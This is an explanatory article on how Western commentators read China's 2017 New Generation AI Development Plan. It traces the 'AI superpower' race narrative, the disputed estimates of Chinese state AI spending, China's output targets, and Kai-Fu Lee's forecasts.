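# Western accounts of China's AI strategy, 2017–2019, and the "AI superpower" consensus

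## What the 2017 plan said and how it came to be read as a bid for supremacy

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many Western readers took it for a centrally directed, massively funded national bet on the technology (the all-in reading). By 2019 that reading had become part of a broader view, the "AI superpower" consensus, that the United States and China were in an AI race and that China was winning or might soon win. The two best-known texts of the consensus are Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) and Gregory Allen's report *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Specialists on Chinese policy disputed the view from the first weeks after the plan's release.

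In deep learning, layered networks of simple computing units learn a task from very large numbers of examples. Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nothing like today's frontier models existed in 2017, and the arguments of those years were mostly about data, talent and money.

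### The text of the plan

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), as one English version renders the title, is an instruction from the cabinet to the rest of the Chinese state. In the opening notice, the cabinet tells provincial governments, ministries and the institutions it controls directly to "carefully implement" the plan. The plan is neither a law nor a budget. In the chapter on resources, the cabinet asks officials to make full use of existing funds and draw in private capital, but gives no total for spending. An office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to advance the work, with yearly assessments.

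On 1 August 2017, within two weeks of the plan's release, four specialists published an English version of the whole text as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). With it they published an analysis, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). The inverted commas around "Lead" suggest that they had doubts about the word.

The State Council set out its goals in three steps. Each step has a target for the yearly output of the core AI industry, which is loosely defined, and a larger target for related industries. The dollar values below use the exchange rate in the Reuters report *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance* (Cadell and Jourdan, 2017).

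| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

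Overall leadership belongs to 2030 alone. For 2025 the promise covers only "some technologies and applications", a qualification that many readers soon dropped.

"Market-dominant" is one of the plan's four basic principles. Companies choose the technical route and take the lead in setting product standards, while government handles planning, policy support, security, regulation and ethical rules. The plan applies the same formula to finance, where public money should guide and the market should dominate. But readers who expected a command economy could quote another principle, which invokes the socialist system's capacity to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", or the section on moving AI between civilian and military users.

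The 2017 plan ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and claimed a lead in speech and image recognition. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, software and components, and that its supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand". Its remedies included AI institutes at universities, more doctoral places, recruitment of scientists from abroad and research on specialised processors. It listed natural language processing, the field from which today's frontier models grew, last among eight key technologies.

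The State Council's plan presents AI as both a tool for social control and a risk the state would need to manage. It says AI systems can give early warning of threats to public security and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which makes their role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". The next paragraph warns that AI is a disruptive technology that may transform employment, violate privacy and unsettle law, with far-reaching effects on economic security and social stability. For public security, the plan calls for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent" police products. To address the risks, it calls for retraining workers, a system to monitor AI's security risks, and initial AI laws and safety assessments by 2025.

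### From a game of Go to a race

The alarmed reading of the plan began with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a deep-learning program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in China, where the authorities blocked live coverage. The plan came out on 20 July. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a part in its ambitions, as Quartz reported at the time. An article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added that the two had helped shape the plan (CNAS, 2017). The phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, came from the same New York Times report.

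Two unnamed advisers are weak evidence for a national turning point, though they were well placed to know. Official interest in AI was also older than the plan. The Wilson Center (2017), another Washington institute, described two earlier central plans with a focus on AI. Ministries had issued one of them, a five-year programme for robotics, in April 2016, only a month after Lee Sedol's defeat, which was hardly enough time to draft it from scratch. AlphaGo most likely sped up work that was already under way.

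Later versions expanded the story. Lee included the "Sputnik Moment" in his book and described its effect on the people of Beijing's technology district, in a passage that the Asia Society reprinted. By December 2019 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, crediting Lee's book, traced the whole effort to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the match.

Reporters meanwhile shortened the plan's timetable. Cadell and Jourdan opened their Reuters story by saying that China would become a world leader in AI by 2025. In December, a CNAS commentary, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), went further and said China had announced that it would lead the world by that year. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) gave the correct date for leadership, 2030, but presented the United States as China's opponent. The plan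 never mentions the United States, and its drafters measured China against "globally advanced levels" and "developed countries".

Eric Schmidt gave this reading its most quoted form at a summit on AI and security in Washington on 1 November 2017. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said he had read China's strategy and found it simple: China would catch up by 2020, "By 2025 they will be better than us", and by 2030 it would dominate the industry. He left out the strategy's passage on chips, theory and talent. He argued that America should now be the one to feel a Sputnik shock, and that it should respond with a national strategy, more money for basic research and an immigration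 policy that let in the best computer scientists, including Iranians.

Those dates were Schmidt's paraphrase of Chinese aims, but when asked for his own forecast, he said he assumed that the American lead would last another five years. After that the two countries might "possibly" be level, and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. In the same session, a questioner from the State Department nevertheless told him that he had said China would be ahead by 2020, and asked about an AI arms race, a term Schmidt resisted. Defense One then ran the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Even Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, who were sceptical of the race, quoted the dates as Schmidt's own warning in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. They also found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016, and more than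 50,000 when they wrote.

By January 2019 the view had reached the World Economic Forum at Davos. The Washington Post, in a report carried by NDTV, wrote that top business leaders there were eager to say that China had taken the lead in AI. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, spoke of an "almost endless stream" of new Chinese companies. The consulting firm PwC had polled nearly 1,400 chief executives worldwide. Of those in China, 84 per cent thought AI would matter more than the internet, against 38 per cent of the Americans. A quarter of those in China reported using AI widely in their firms, against 5 per cent of the Americans. In *Davos special edition*, Frederick Kempe (2019), president of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that Xi had declared "a sort of space race or Manhattan Project" and that China was on track for the commanding heights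 of AI.

This was weak evidence about technology, because PwC had measured what executives believed and what they reported about their own companies, and a Chinese manager in 2019 had good reason to claim enthusiasm for a state priority. Liang Hua, chairman of the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, was among the less enthusiastic people in Davos. He told reporters that AI would be important, but "we shouldn't overstate that role."

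### Allison's case

The fullest statement of the alarm came in December 2019, when *The National Interest* published *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* by Allison, who was known for the thesis that rising and ruling powers tend towards war. He thought the United States would have the advantage if the next decade brought more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, because it could recruit the most gifted people from the whole world. But if the decade was spent applying known methods, he thought China would have the advantage even if its laboratories were no better than American ones. Applying those methods well depends on data, and China had more people, fewer legal limits on collecting information about them, and cheap labour to clean it.

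Allison backed this with a long list of indicators. WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international test of facial recognition. Chinese start-ups received five of every ten venture-capital dollars invested in AI in 2018, and American start-ups received four. China graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. The Allen Institute, an American research centre, projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 1 per cent of AI papers by 2025.

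The political part of the argument is the most original. Since the fall of the Soviet Union, Allison wrote, Americans had assumed that authoritarian governments must eventually fail. The Communist Party has to govern 1.4 billion people and keep the loyalty of its own 90 million members, and Allison regarded internal opposition as the most serious threat Xi faced. AI could let the Party watch, predict and respond to people's behavior on a scale no earlier autocracy had managed. Stronger central authority would in turn help improve the technology: the government had given the leading facial-recognition firms access to its photographs of the whole population, and better systems would further increase its control. AI would strengthen companies and armies in both China and the United States, but "it profoundly strengthens the governance system in only one country." Because AI could also help the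 Party survive, Allison called it an "existential priority" and expected China to be the more determined competitor.

The State Council's word "irreplaceable" lends this some support. But Allison reasoned mainly from the Party's situation and from a comparison with how Amazon keeps its customers, and he passed over the drafters' worry that AI might disturb the stability it was meant to secure. Many of his indicators measured the size of the Chinese market or the success of phones, drones and 5G equipment, neither of which is strong evidence about AI. He conceded that patents vary in worth, that China trailed in breakthrough papers, and that the United States would keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for a decade. He gave that last point little weight because, in his view, "brainpower matters more than computing power." He forecast a narrow American lead for five years, after which China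 would catch up and quickly pull ahead.

Schmidt had given almost the same forecast in 2017. In the 2019 essay, Allison thanked a technology leader who wished to remain anonymous, and when the essay reappeared in August 2020 as the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, Schmidt was its co-author. Two of the most prominent warnings of the period therefore came partly from Schmidt, whom the 2019 version had quoted as an outside authority. In November 2024, as the five years ended, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that Schmidt had told a Harvard forum moderated by Allison that the United States was falling behind.

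### The effect on US policy

The influence is easiest to document in Congress and the Pentagon. In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill for an independent commission on AI and national security. The Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) and Nextgov's *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?* (2018) both presented the bill in the context of Chinese activity, and Nextgov reported that lawmakers and technologists feared falling behind. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, who co-sponsored the Senate version, said she hoped the commission would help the country "stay ahead of countries like China" (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2018). *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018) reported that in May 2018 the Defense Secretary wrote to President Trump to ask for a national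 strategy that would keep up with the plans of China and others. MeriTalk noted that the White House had by then already announced its own committee on AI research.

The link is looser for the American AI Initiative, which Trump created on 11 February 2019 by executive order (*Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2019). The order directed agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open up federal data and computing resources, train workers and draw up a plan to protect the American advantage from "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries". It does not name China, and its opening paragraph calls the United States the world leader. *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2019) reported that the order followed large investment pledges by China and other countries, but this shows only the sequence of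 events. American technology leaders had also been lobbying for a strategy. The order came with no new money, which dismayed the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He told O'Brien that other countries, "especially China", were investing far more aggressively and closing the gap.

Stefanik's commission became the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice chair. In November 2017 both had called for an American response like the one to Sputnik, as Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) recorded. The commission repeated the comparison in its interim report of November 2019, writing that China was investing billions while US federal research funding had fallen back to "pre-Sputnik levels", as quoted in Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019). But when Schmidt presented the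 report, he added that the best and most original papers still came from the West, according to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. In his essay, published a month later with Schmidt as an unnamed collaborator, Allison predicted that China would pull ahead soon after 2024.

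## Was the plan an all-in bet?

The all-in reading combined two claims, that the Chinese state controlled the country's AI effort from the top and that it was committing its funds to AI. A November commentary from CNAS (2018) made both, describing China as a "top-down command economy" that was directing its funds and best minds into AI. The plan's translators had doubted the claim about state control since August 2017, but nobody tested the claim about money in detail until the end of 2019.

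### What the translators thought

Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, who wrote the first part of DigiChina's analysis, said of the plan, "It is not a moonshot." Sending someone to the Moon and back was a single, clear objective, but the 2017 plan looked to him more like "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", with little on how to achieve them apart from spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose agreement the drafters needed. He saw a precedent in "informatization", China's long campaign to bring government and the economy online, which had also pursued several aims at once. Internet use grew quickly and some companies did very well, but officials neglected security and compatibility, and the resulting faults were still causing problems in 2017.

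Creemers took the plan seriously. Officials commit political capital to such a document, and he expected considerable resources to follow. But he thought foreigners had misunderstood its purpose. Military modernisation was one of its many goals, but the drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city transport and the conduct of civil servants.

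Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School concluded that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan in order to stay relevant. The plan linked AI to almost every other science programme. Yet Triolo and Webster doubted that officials could lead the field, because private companies held the crucial data and could pay for the best researchers. They expected Chinese firms to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". They also asked what leadership would mean, since a company with unrivalled Chinese-language software might not be able to sell it for use in other languages.

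Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, was more impressed by the same text. She saw it as "an extensive and detailed agenda" with significant funding, rather than the wish list Creemers described, and thought China might overtake the United States. She pointed to the means of achieving its goals: programmes to recruit scientists from abroad, new university institutes, purchases of foreign companies, and a national strategy for sharing advances between civilian and military users. She also noted the weaknesses the drafters admitted, and warned that moving a breakthrough from one domain to another would not always be easy.

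The four accounts disagreed about how far a detailed plan is evidence that a state can carry it out, which nobody could settle from the plan's text alone. They were closer on money. All four expected the state to spend heavily, and none gave a total.

### Older plans and rival ministries

In March 2018, the Oxford University report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) treated two common beliefs as myths: that China's AI planning had started with the 2017 plan, and that its approach was top-down and monolithic.

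Earlier policy documents provide evidence against the first belief. In 2006 the State Council issued a long-term science plan with sixteen "megaprojects", large state programmes for chosen technologies. A 2016 plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. That year, four agencies also adopted a three-year AI programme that aimed at a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. AI joined a newer list of megaprojects in February 2017, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued its 2017 plan. In Ding's view, that plan formalised an existing priority and gave it national standing.

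Ding countered the second belief by describing a contest between ministries. The 2016 programme had given four agencies a mandate for AI, but the 2017 plan gave the implementation office to the science ministry and omitted the other three. The industry ministry then published its own action plan in December 2017, and fifteen agencies were involved by the time the new office opened. Local governments, universities and companies were also pursuing their own interests. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, announced $15 billion for AI-related research in October 2017.

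This kind of rivalry can exist alongside strong direction from above, and Ding thought the central government played an important guiding role. The industry ministry had called in 30 leading companies to help set its targets. Central officials were also exploring ways, including Party committees and special shareholdings, to gain more influence over the largest technology firms.

Ding compares AI with biotechnology, which the state made a priority in the 1980s. The state planned thirty national laboratories and allocated about 1.5 billion yuan to biotechnology by 2000. Yet only 2.5 per cent of the new molecules discovered between 2007 and 2015 came from China, against 56.3 per cent from the United States. The parallel is imperfect because Chinese biotechnology had no companies as rich as Alibaba. That difference supports Triolo and Webster, who had expected private firms to matter more than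 the plan.

### How much the state was spending

The largest figure in circulation came from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. In July 2018 she estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen wrote that China did not disclose what its national and local governments spent on AI, but that the total was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He added that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion.

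In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (December 2019), Acharya and Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, tried to estimate China's public spending on AI research and development (R&D) from government budgets. The finance ministry's accounts for 2018 show what central and local government spent on R&D, but have no line for AI. So for each type of civilian research, they chose a programme that publishes its projects, estimated the share that went to AI, and applied that share to the whole budget line.

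| Type of R&D | Government spending in 2018 | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion yuan ($90–290 million) |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | 11–37 billion yuan ($1.6–5.4 billion) |
| All civilian R&D | 436.7 billion yuan | | 11.7–39 billion yuan ($1.7–5.7 billion) |
| Defence R&D | Up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion yuan ($0.3–2.7 billion) |
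| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

The sample for basic research was the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A keyword search of its grants put AI's share of the funding at 3.1 per cent. The foundation's own accounts for its main programme put the share at 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included.

The applied share matters far more to the total and is harder to estimate. Acharya and Arnold reviewed 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programmes, which listed 594 sub-projects. Only 22 passed a strict test, which required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. A looser test that also included robotics and "smart" systems admitted 85. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so the researchers assumed that each programme divided its money equally. This produced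 shares of 3 and 13 per cent. They rounded the higher one down to 10 because many of the looser matches would mostly fund hardware.

The defence figure is much closer to guesswork. The finance ministry did not assign 308.8 billion yuan of its science budget to any purpose. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this money was military, which they considered highly unlikely, and that 60 per cent of it went to R&D. They then assumed that AI's share of that R&D was similar to its civilian share.

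They had only low to moderate confidence in their answer of "a few billion dollars", but were more confident in ruling out tens of billions a year. Their figures support that conclusion. Leaving the 13 per cent share unrounded raises the upper limit for civilian and military work combined to only about $10 billion. Spending would reach $20 billion only if AI received more than a fifth of all the R&D money in their calculation, military included.

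*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a parallel study for the US government, found even less AI spending. It sorted Chinese projects by the definition that US agencies use for their own AI budgets, and by that standard AI took only 0.7 per cent of the key programmes' money. Colvin and colleagues identified $138 million of civilian spending that was at least partly comparable with American figures, and called this a lower bound. They thought nobody could credibly estimate a national total, because the two programmes with full data made up only about a tenth of the Chinese government's civilian R&D. This is a serious objection to Acharya and Arnold's method. But both teams had sampled programmes that were likely to contain AI projects, so scaling up from them is more likely to overstate the total than to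 understate it.

US civilian agencies planned to spend nearly $1 billion on AI R&D in fiscal 2020 and the Pentagon about $4 billion, according to the budget figures that Acharya and Arnold cited. The two governments' spending was therefore of the same order of magnitude. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* pointed out that this would undercut some of the assumptions behind calls for more American spending, such as the one Schmidt's commission had made a month earlier.

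### Why the estimates were so far apart

The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of spending. An R&D budget excludes what a police force spends on a facial-recognition system and what a city invests in an AI company. Jamieson had not limited her estimate to research, or even to government spending, and she did not publicly explain her method. Others misused the number. Acharya and Arnold cited an article in *The Hill* that compared her $70 billion with the Pentagon's $4 billion for research.

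Much of the money in the headlines belonged to guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds, often run by local governments, that buy stakes in companies. By the end of 2018 China had announced more than a thousand of them, with targets of over $1.7 trillion. Acharya and Arnold identified 48 that seemed to have an interest in AI or other strategic technology, with a combined target of $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 would have had at most about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in 2018, an unusually fast pace, they spent about $40 billion, of which $2–8 billion might have gone to AI. Adding the top of that range to the highest R&D estimate gives only about $16 billion.

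The money also bought less research than the total suggests. Fund managers had strong reasons to prefer safe investments, and capital often went to established companies or industrial parks. The United States has no close equivalent in its federal budget. Acharya and Arnold thought the funds should be compared with American venture capital and other private investment, and they expected that comparison to favor the United States.

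Local pledges also look smaller on closer inspection. Tianjin later announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), close in size to Allen's two examples. Colvin and colleagues objected to comparing this fund with federal research spending because the Tianjin sum did not appear to be annual, reserved for R&D or actual spending. Guidance funds may take up to ten years to spend their capital. Over ten years, the Tianjin fund would spend about $1.5 billion a year, if the money arrives at all.

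Allen did not say what period his "tens of billions" covered. The phrase may well be right as a running total of pledges, investments and purchases by every level of government, but it does not show that China was outspending the United States on AI research.

### Did China meet its output targets?

Readers can check the plan's results against its targets for the core AI industry. These targets are for gross output, which Ding defined as an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. He cited a market-research estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan meant tenfold growth in three years.

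A vice-minister of industry put the core AI industry at 51 billion yuan for 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). Two months later another vice-minister gave 77 billion for the first half of 2020, according to China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020). Doubling that gives 154 billion for the year, just over the target. But a research institute under the same ministry put the "AI industry" at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1 per cent on the year, in a report carried by Xinhua (2021). That growth rate implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure for the core. Whether China narrowly met the first target or doubled it depends on what counts as the AI industry.

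For 2025 the margin is much wider. The minister of industry, Li Lecheng, said the core industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target of 400 billion and already above the 2030 target. The ministry's institute had counted over 900 billion for 2024, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). A report on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), citing the National Bureau of Statistics, gave 1.2 trillion as the expected figure for 2026, a year later than the minister's, but the official numbers are far above the 2025 target on either date.

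These numbers probably don't all measure the same thing. Peng, Peng and Chen (2022), in *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence*, found no unified standard for AI accounts in China or elsewhere. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, were still proposing one, and Geng works at the statistics bureau's research institute. Their proposed core industry includes chip manufacturing, drones, industrial and household robots, and digital content such as online music, films and games. The 2016 programme that Ding used as his guide kept smart robots outside the core. The ministry may not have reached its total this way, but the proposal shows how broad the category can be.

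Ma (2026) reported in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* that an institute under the industry ministry expected the "core industries for smart economy" to reach 12.6 trillion yuan by 2030. That is more than the plan's targets for core and related industries combined.

China's AI industry grew very fast, but because the industry has no fixed definition, nobody can say by how much it beat the target. The plan may not have caused the growth, since demand for AI also rose sharply in countries that had no such plan.

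### From crackdown to AI Plus

In late 2020 the Chinese government began cracking down on some of the companies that Triolo and Webster had expected to lead. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April for abusing its market position. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. The crackdown began to ease in 2022.

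The regulators were concerned about market power, financial risk and control of data, and were not trying to stop AI research. But the technology groups were paying for much of that research. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (June 2023), Ding said the best Chinese laboratories, including those of Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet targets for making money. Pressure on the parent companies' business therefore put their AI work at risk too. A government that had staked everything on AI would have had good reason to spare these companies, but China's put other aims first.

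In the same interview, Ding gave a mixed answer when asked whether policy had become more centralised since his 2018 report. He said a recent reform had given the science ministry a stronger role in setting the overall direction, partly because of worries about dependence on foreign technology. The reform had also taken away the ministry's control of large research grants, which might return some power to scientists.

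The push from the top became much stronger in August 2025, when the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy. The policy set goals for AI use across the economy, public services and government, including over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The agency that oversees the central state-owned companies has run its own "AI+" campaign, which has sped up valuable applications and data sharing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering page. In March 2026 the government's annual work report called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and for very large computing clusters, according to Xinhua. The five-year plan adopted that month continues AI Plus through 2030. The minister said that over 30 per cent of manufacturers above a modest size had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

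The case against the all-in reading is weakest on guidance funds, through which the state has put more money into AI companies than the sceptics' figures for 2018 would suggest. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* cites an estimate that these funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is under $8 billion a year, which is within Acharya and Arnold's range. But China began to rely on guidance funds only around 2014. If most of the money came after that, the yearly average would be closer to $18 billion, more than twice their upper limit. The two estimates may still be compatible, because the newer one counts everything the funds put into AI firms, while Acharya and Arnold tried to isolate spending on AI itself.

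By comparison, the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's policy chapter. Chinese state support was probably much larger over the same years, although the state can later sell a stake in a company, whereas it doesn't get a grant back. The United States leads in private investment, which came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, over one and a half times what the Chinese guidance funds had invested in 24 years. It also invested far more than China and Europe combined in generative AI, which produces text and images, though Stanford HAI warns that figures for private investment probably understate China's total.

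The all-in reading is therefore closer to the truth in 2026 than it was in 2017. AI Plus gives the whole state a common task with target dates and adoption rates, and public spending has reached a scale that the 2017 plan did not specify. But companies still carry out most of the work, as the translators expected, and the largest investment in AI is private and American. The policies of 2025 and 2026 are also poor evidence of what Beijing had decided in 2017, because it cracked down on its leading technology firms in between.

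## Kai-Fu Lee's case that China would lead in applying AI

Kai-Fu Lee based his case for China more on its companies than on state money. Born in Taiwan and raised in the United States, Lee trained as an AI researcher, worked at Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's China business until 2009. He then founded an investment firm, Sinovation Ventures. His book *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018. The next month, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* in New York, he said that his firm invested almost only in China and that AI was its biggest area. He therefore had a financial stake in his prediction, though his work also gave him a close view of the companies he described.

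Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was ahead only in making money from AI and putting it to use, and that its technology was "still substantially behind". Readers often took away a broader claim. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summed up Lee's book as a forecast that China would overtake the United States as the global leader in AI within a decade. NYU Tandon's notice of one of his talks, *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, shortened that to as little as two years.

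### From discovery to implementation

Lee (2018) wrote in *The Four Waves of A.I.* that AI had seen "only one true breakthrough in 60 years", deep learning, and that the main task now was to apply it, as earlier generations had applied electricity. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Lee and Matt Sheehan of the Paulson Institute called this a move from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In their account, a country's strength in an age of discovery depends on a small number of brilliant researchers, while implementation depends more on large numbers of competent engineers, data, entrepreneurs and a helpful government. They thought China was well placed in all four.

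They conceded that nearly all of the ten best AI researchers, and most of the best hundred, worked in the United States or Canada. But authors with Chinese names had increased their share of papers in the top hundred AI journals and conferences from 23.2 per cent in 2006 to 42.8 per cent in 2015. Lee told the Council that China had more AI engineers than the United States below the very top level. Ding's 2018 report used figures that contradict this, with about 39,200 AI experts in China and 78,700 in the United States. These figures are not conclusive, because definitions of an expert vary widely, but Lee gave only rough estimates when asked the same question.

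Lee and Sheehan borrowed a distinction from the American investor Peter Thiel to compare entrepreneurs in the two countries. They argued that Silicon Valley was good at going from "0 to 1", or inventing something new, while China was good at going from "1 to n", or improving and spreading something that already worked. Once a business model had succeeded, hundreds of Chinese start-ups would copy it and compete until only a few survived. Lee and Sheehan admitted that this wasted a great deal of labour and capital, but thought it a very thorough way to find profitable uses of a technology.

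They saw the 2017 plan much as its translators did, as a signal to local officials and not as a "top-down blueprint", so the co-author of the best-known "AI superpower" book did not hold the all-in reading. An official who backed a successful AI project could expect credit, and one whose project failed could point to Beijing's approval. A mayor might therefore let Alibaba install a traffic system, or a university president might open an institute for factory automation.

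Lee and Sheehan stated two limits to their argument. They set semiconductors aside because the subject was technically complex and its future uncertain. They also wrote that another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning could bring back an age of discovery and a major American advantage. How long that advantage lasted would depend on whether the discovery came from a university, which would publish it, or from a company that could keep it secret.

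### Breadth, quality and depth of data

Lee's case relied most on data. He and Sheehan held that competent engineers with a lot of data will generally build a better system than the world's best scientists with less. They divided data into three dimensions.

Breadth is the number of people who use a service. They judged the two countries roughly even on this measure, because China had more users at home but American companies drew theirs from the whole world. Quality is how well an organisation has structured and labelled its records, and they gave the United States a clear lead because American companies and public bodies used more business software. Depth is how much a service records about each user, and they put China ahead. Chinese people used their phones to buy vegetables, pay water bills, take out loans and book bus tickets, and accounted for 68 per cent of the world's rides on shared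 bikes and ride-hailing services.

At the Council, Lee estimated that a Chinese company had about ten times the data of an equivalent American one, assuming that China had three to four times as many users and three to four times as much depth. The assumption about users conflicts with his own essay, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* he said that Google probably had more users than the Chinese internet company Tencent. If the number of users is equal, the advantage falls to three to four times, and that doesn't account for the better quality of American data.

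### The four waves

Lee expected AI to arrive in four overlapping waves. For each wave, he divided 100 points between the two countries in *AI Superpowers*, once for their capabilities in 2018 and once for those he expected five years later. He based the scores on his own judgement, not a formula.

| Wave | Example | 2018 | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Choosing videos or advertisements from a user's clicks | 50–50 | 60–40 for China |
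| Business AI | Predicting loan defaults from a bank's records | 90–10 for the US | A smaller gap |
| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 60–40 for China | 80–20 for China |
| Autonomous AI | Driverless cars and robots | 90–10 for the US | A smaller gap |

For internet AI, Lee could point to TikTok. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, used AI recommendations to make it the world's most downloaded app, as VentureBeat noted in a report on Lee's October 2025 talk. American companies copied Chinese short-video features. But China trailed in chatbots, the new internet product of 2023. Lee said in a May 2024 interview that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough (Fortune, 2024). In the 2025 talk, he still described a Chinese lead in consumer AI as "likely to happen". His 60–40 forecast was probably premature for 2023, but may be about right now for shopping and entertainment.

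Lee's forecast was better supported for perception AI. Facial recognition for public surveillance was already a Chinese speciality in 2018, according to Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*, and in 2025 Lee said that China had put computer vision, speech recognition and translation to wider use. This supports the direction of his forecast, though wider use doesn't show that the technology was better. General-purpose models can now also interpret images and speech, so perception is no longer as separate a field.

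The American lead in business AI has lasted. Lee said in 2025 that the United States would "clearly" lead in adoption by companies, because Chinese firms were not used to paying for software subscriptions. He did not expect that to change soon.

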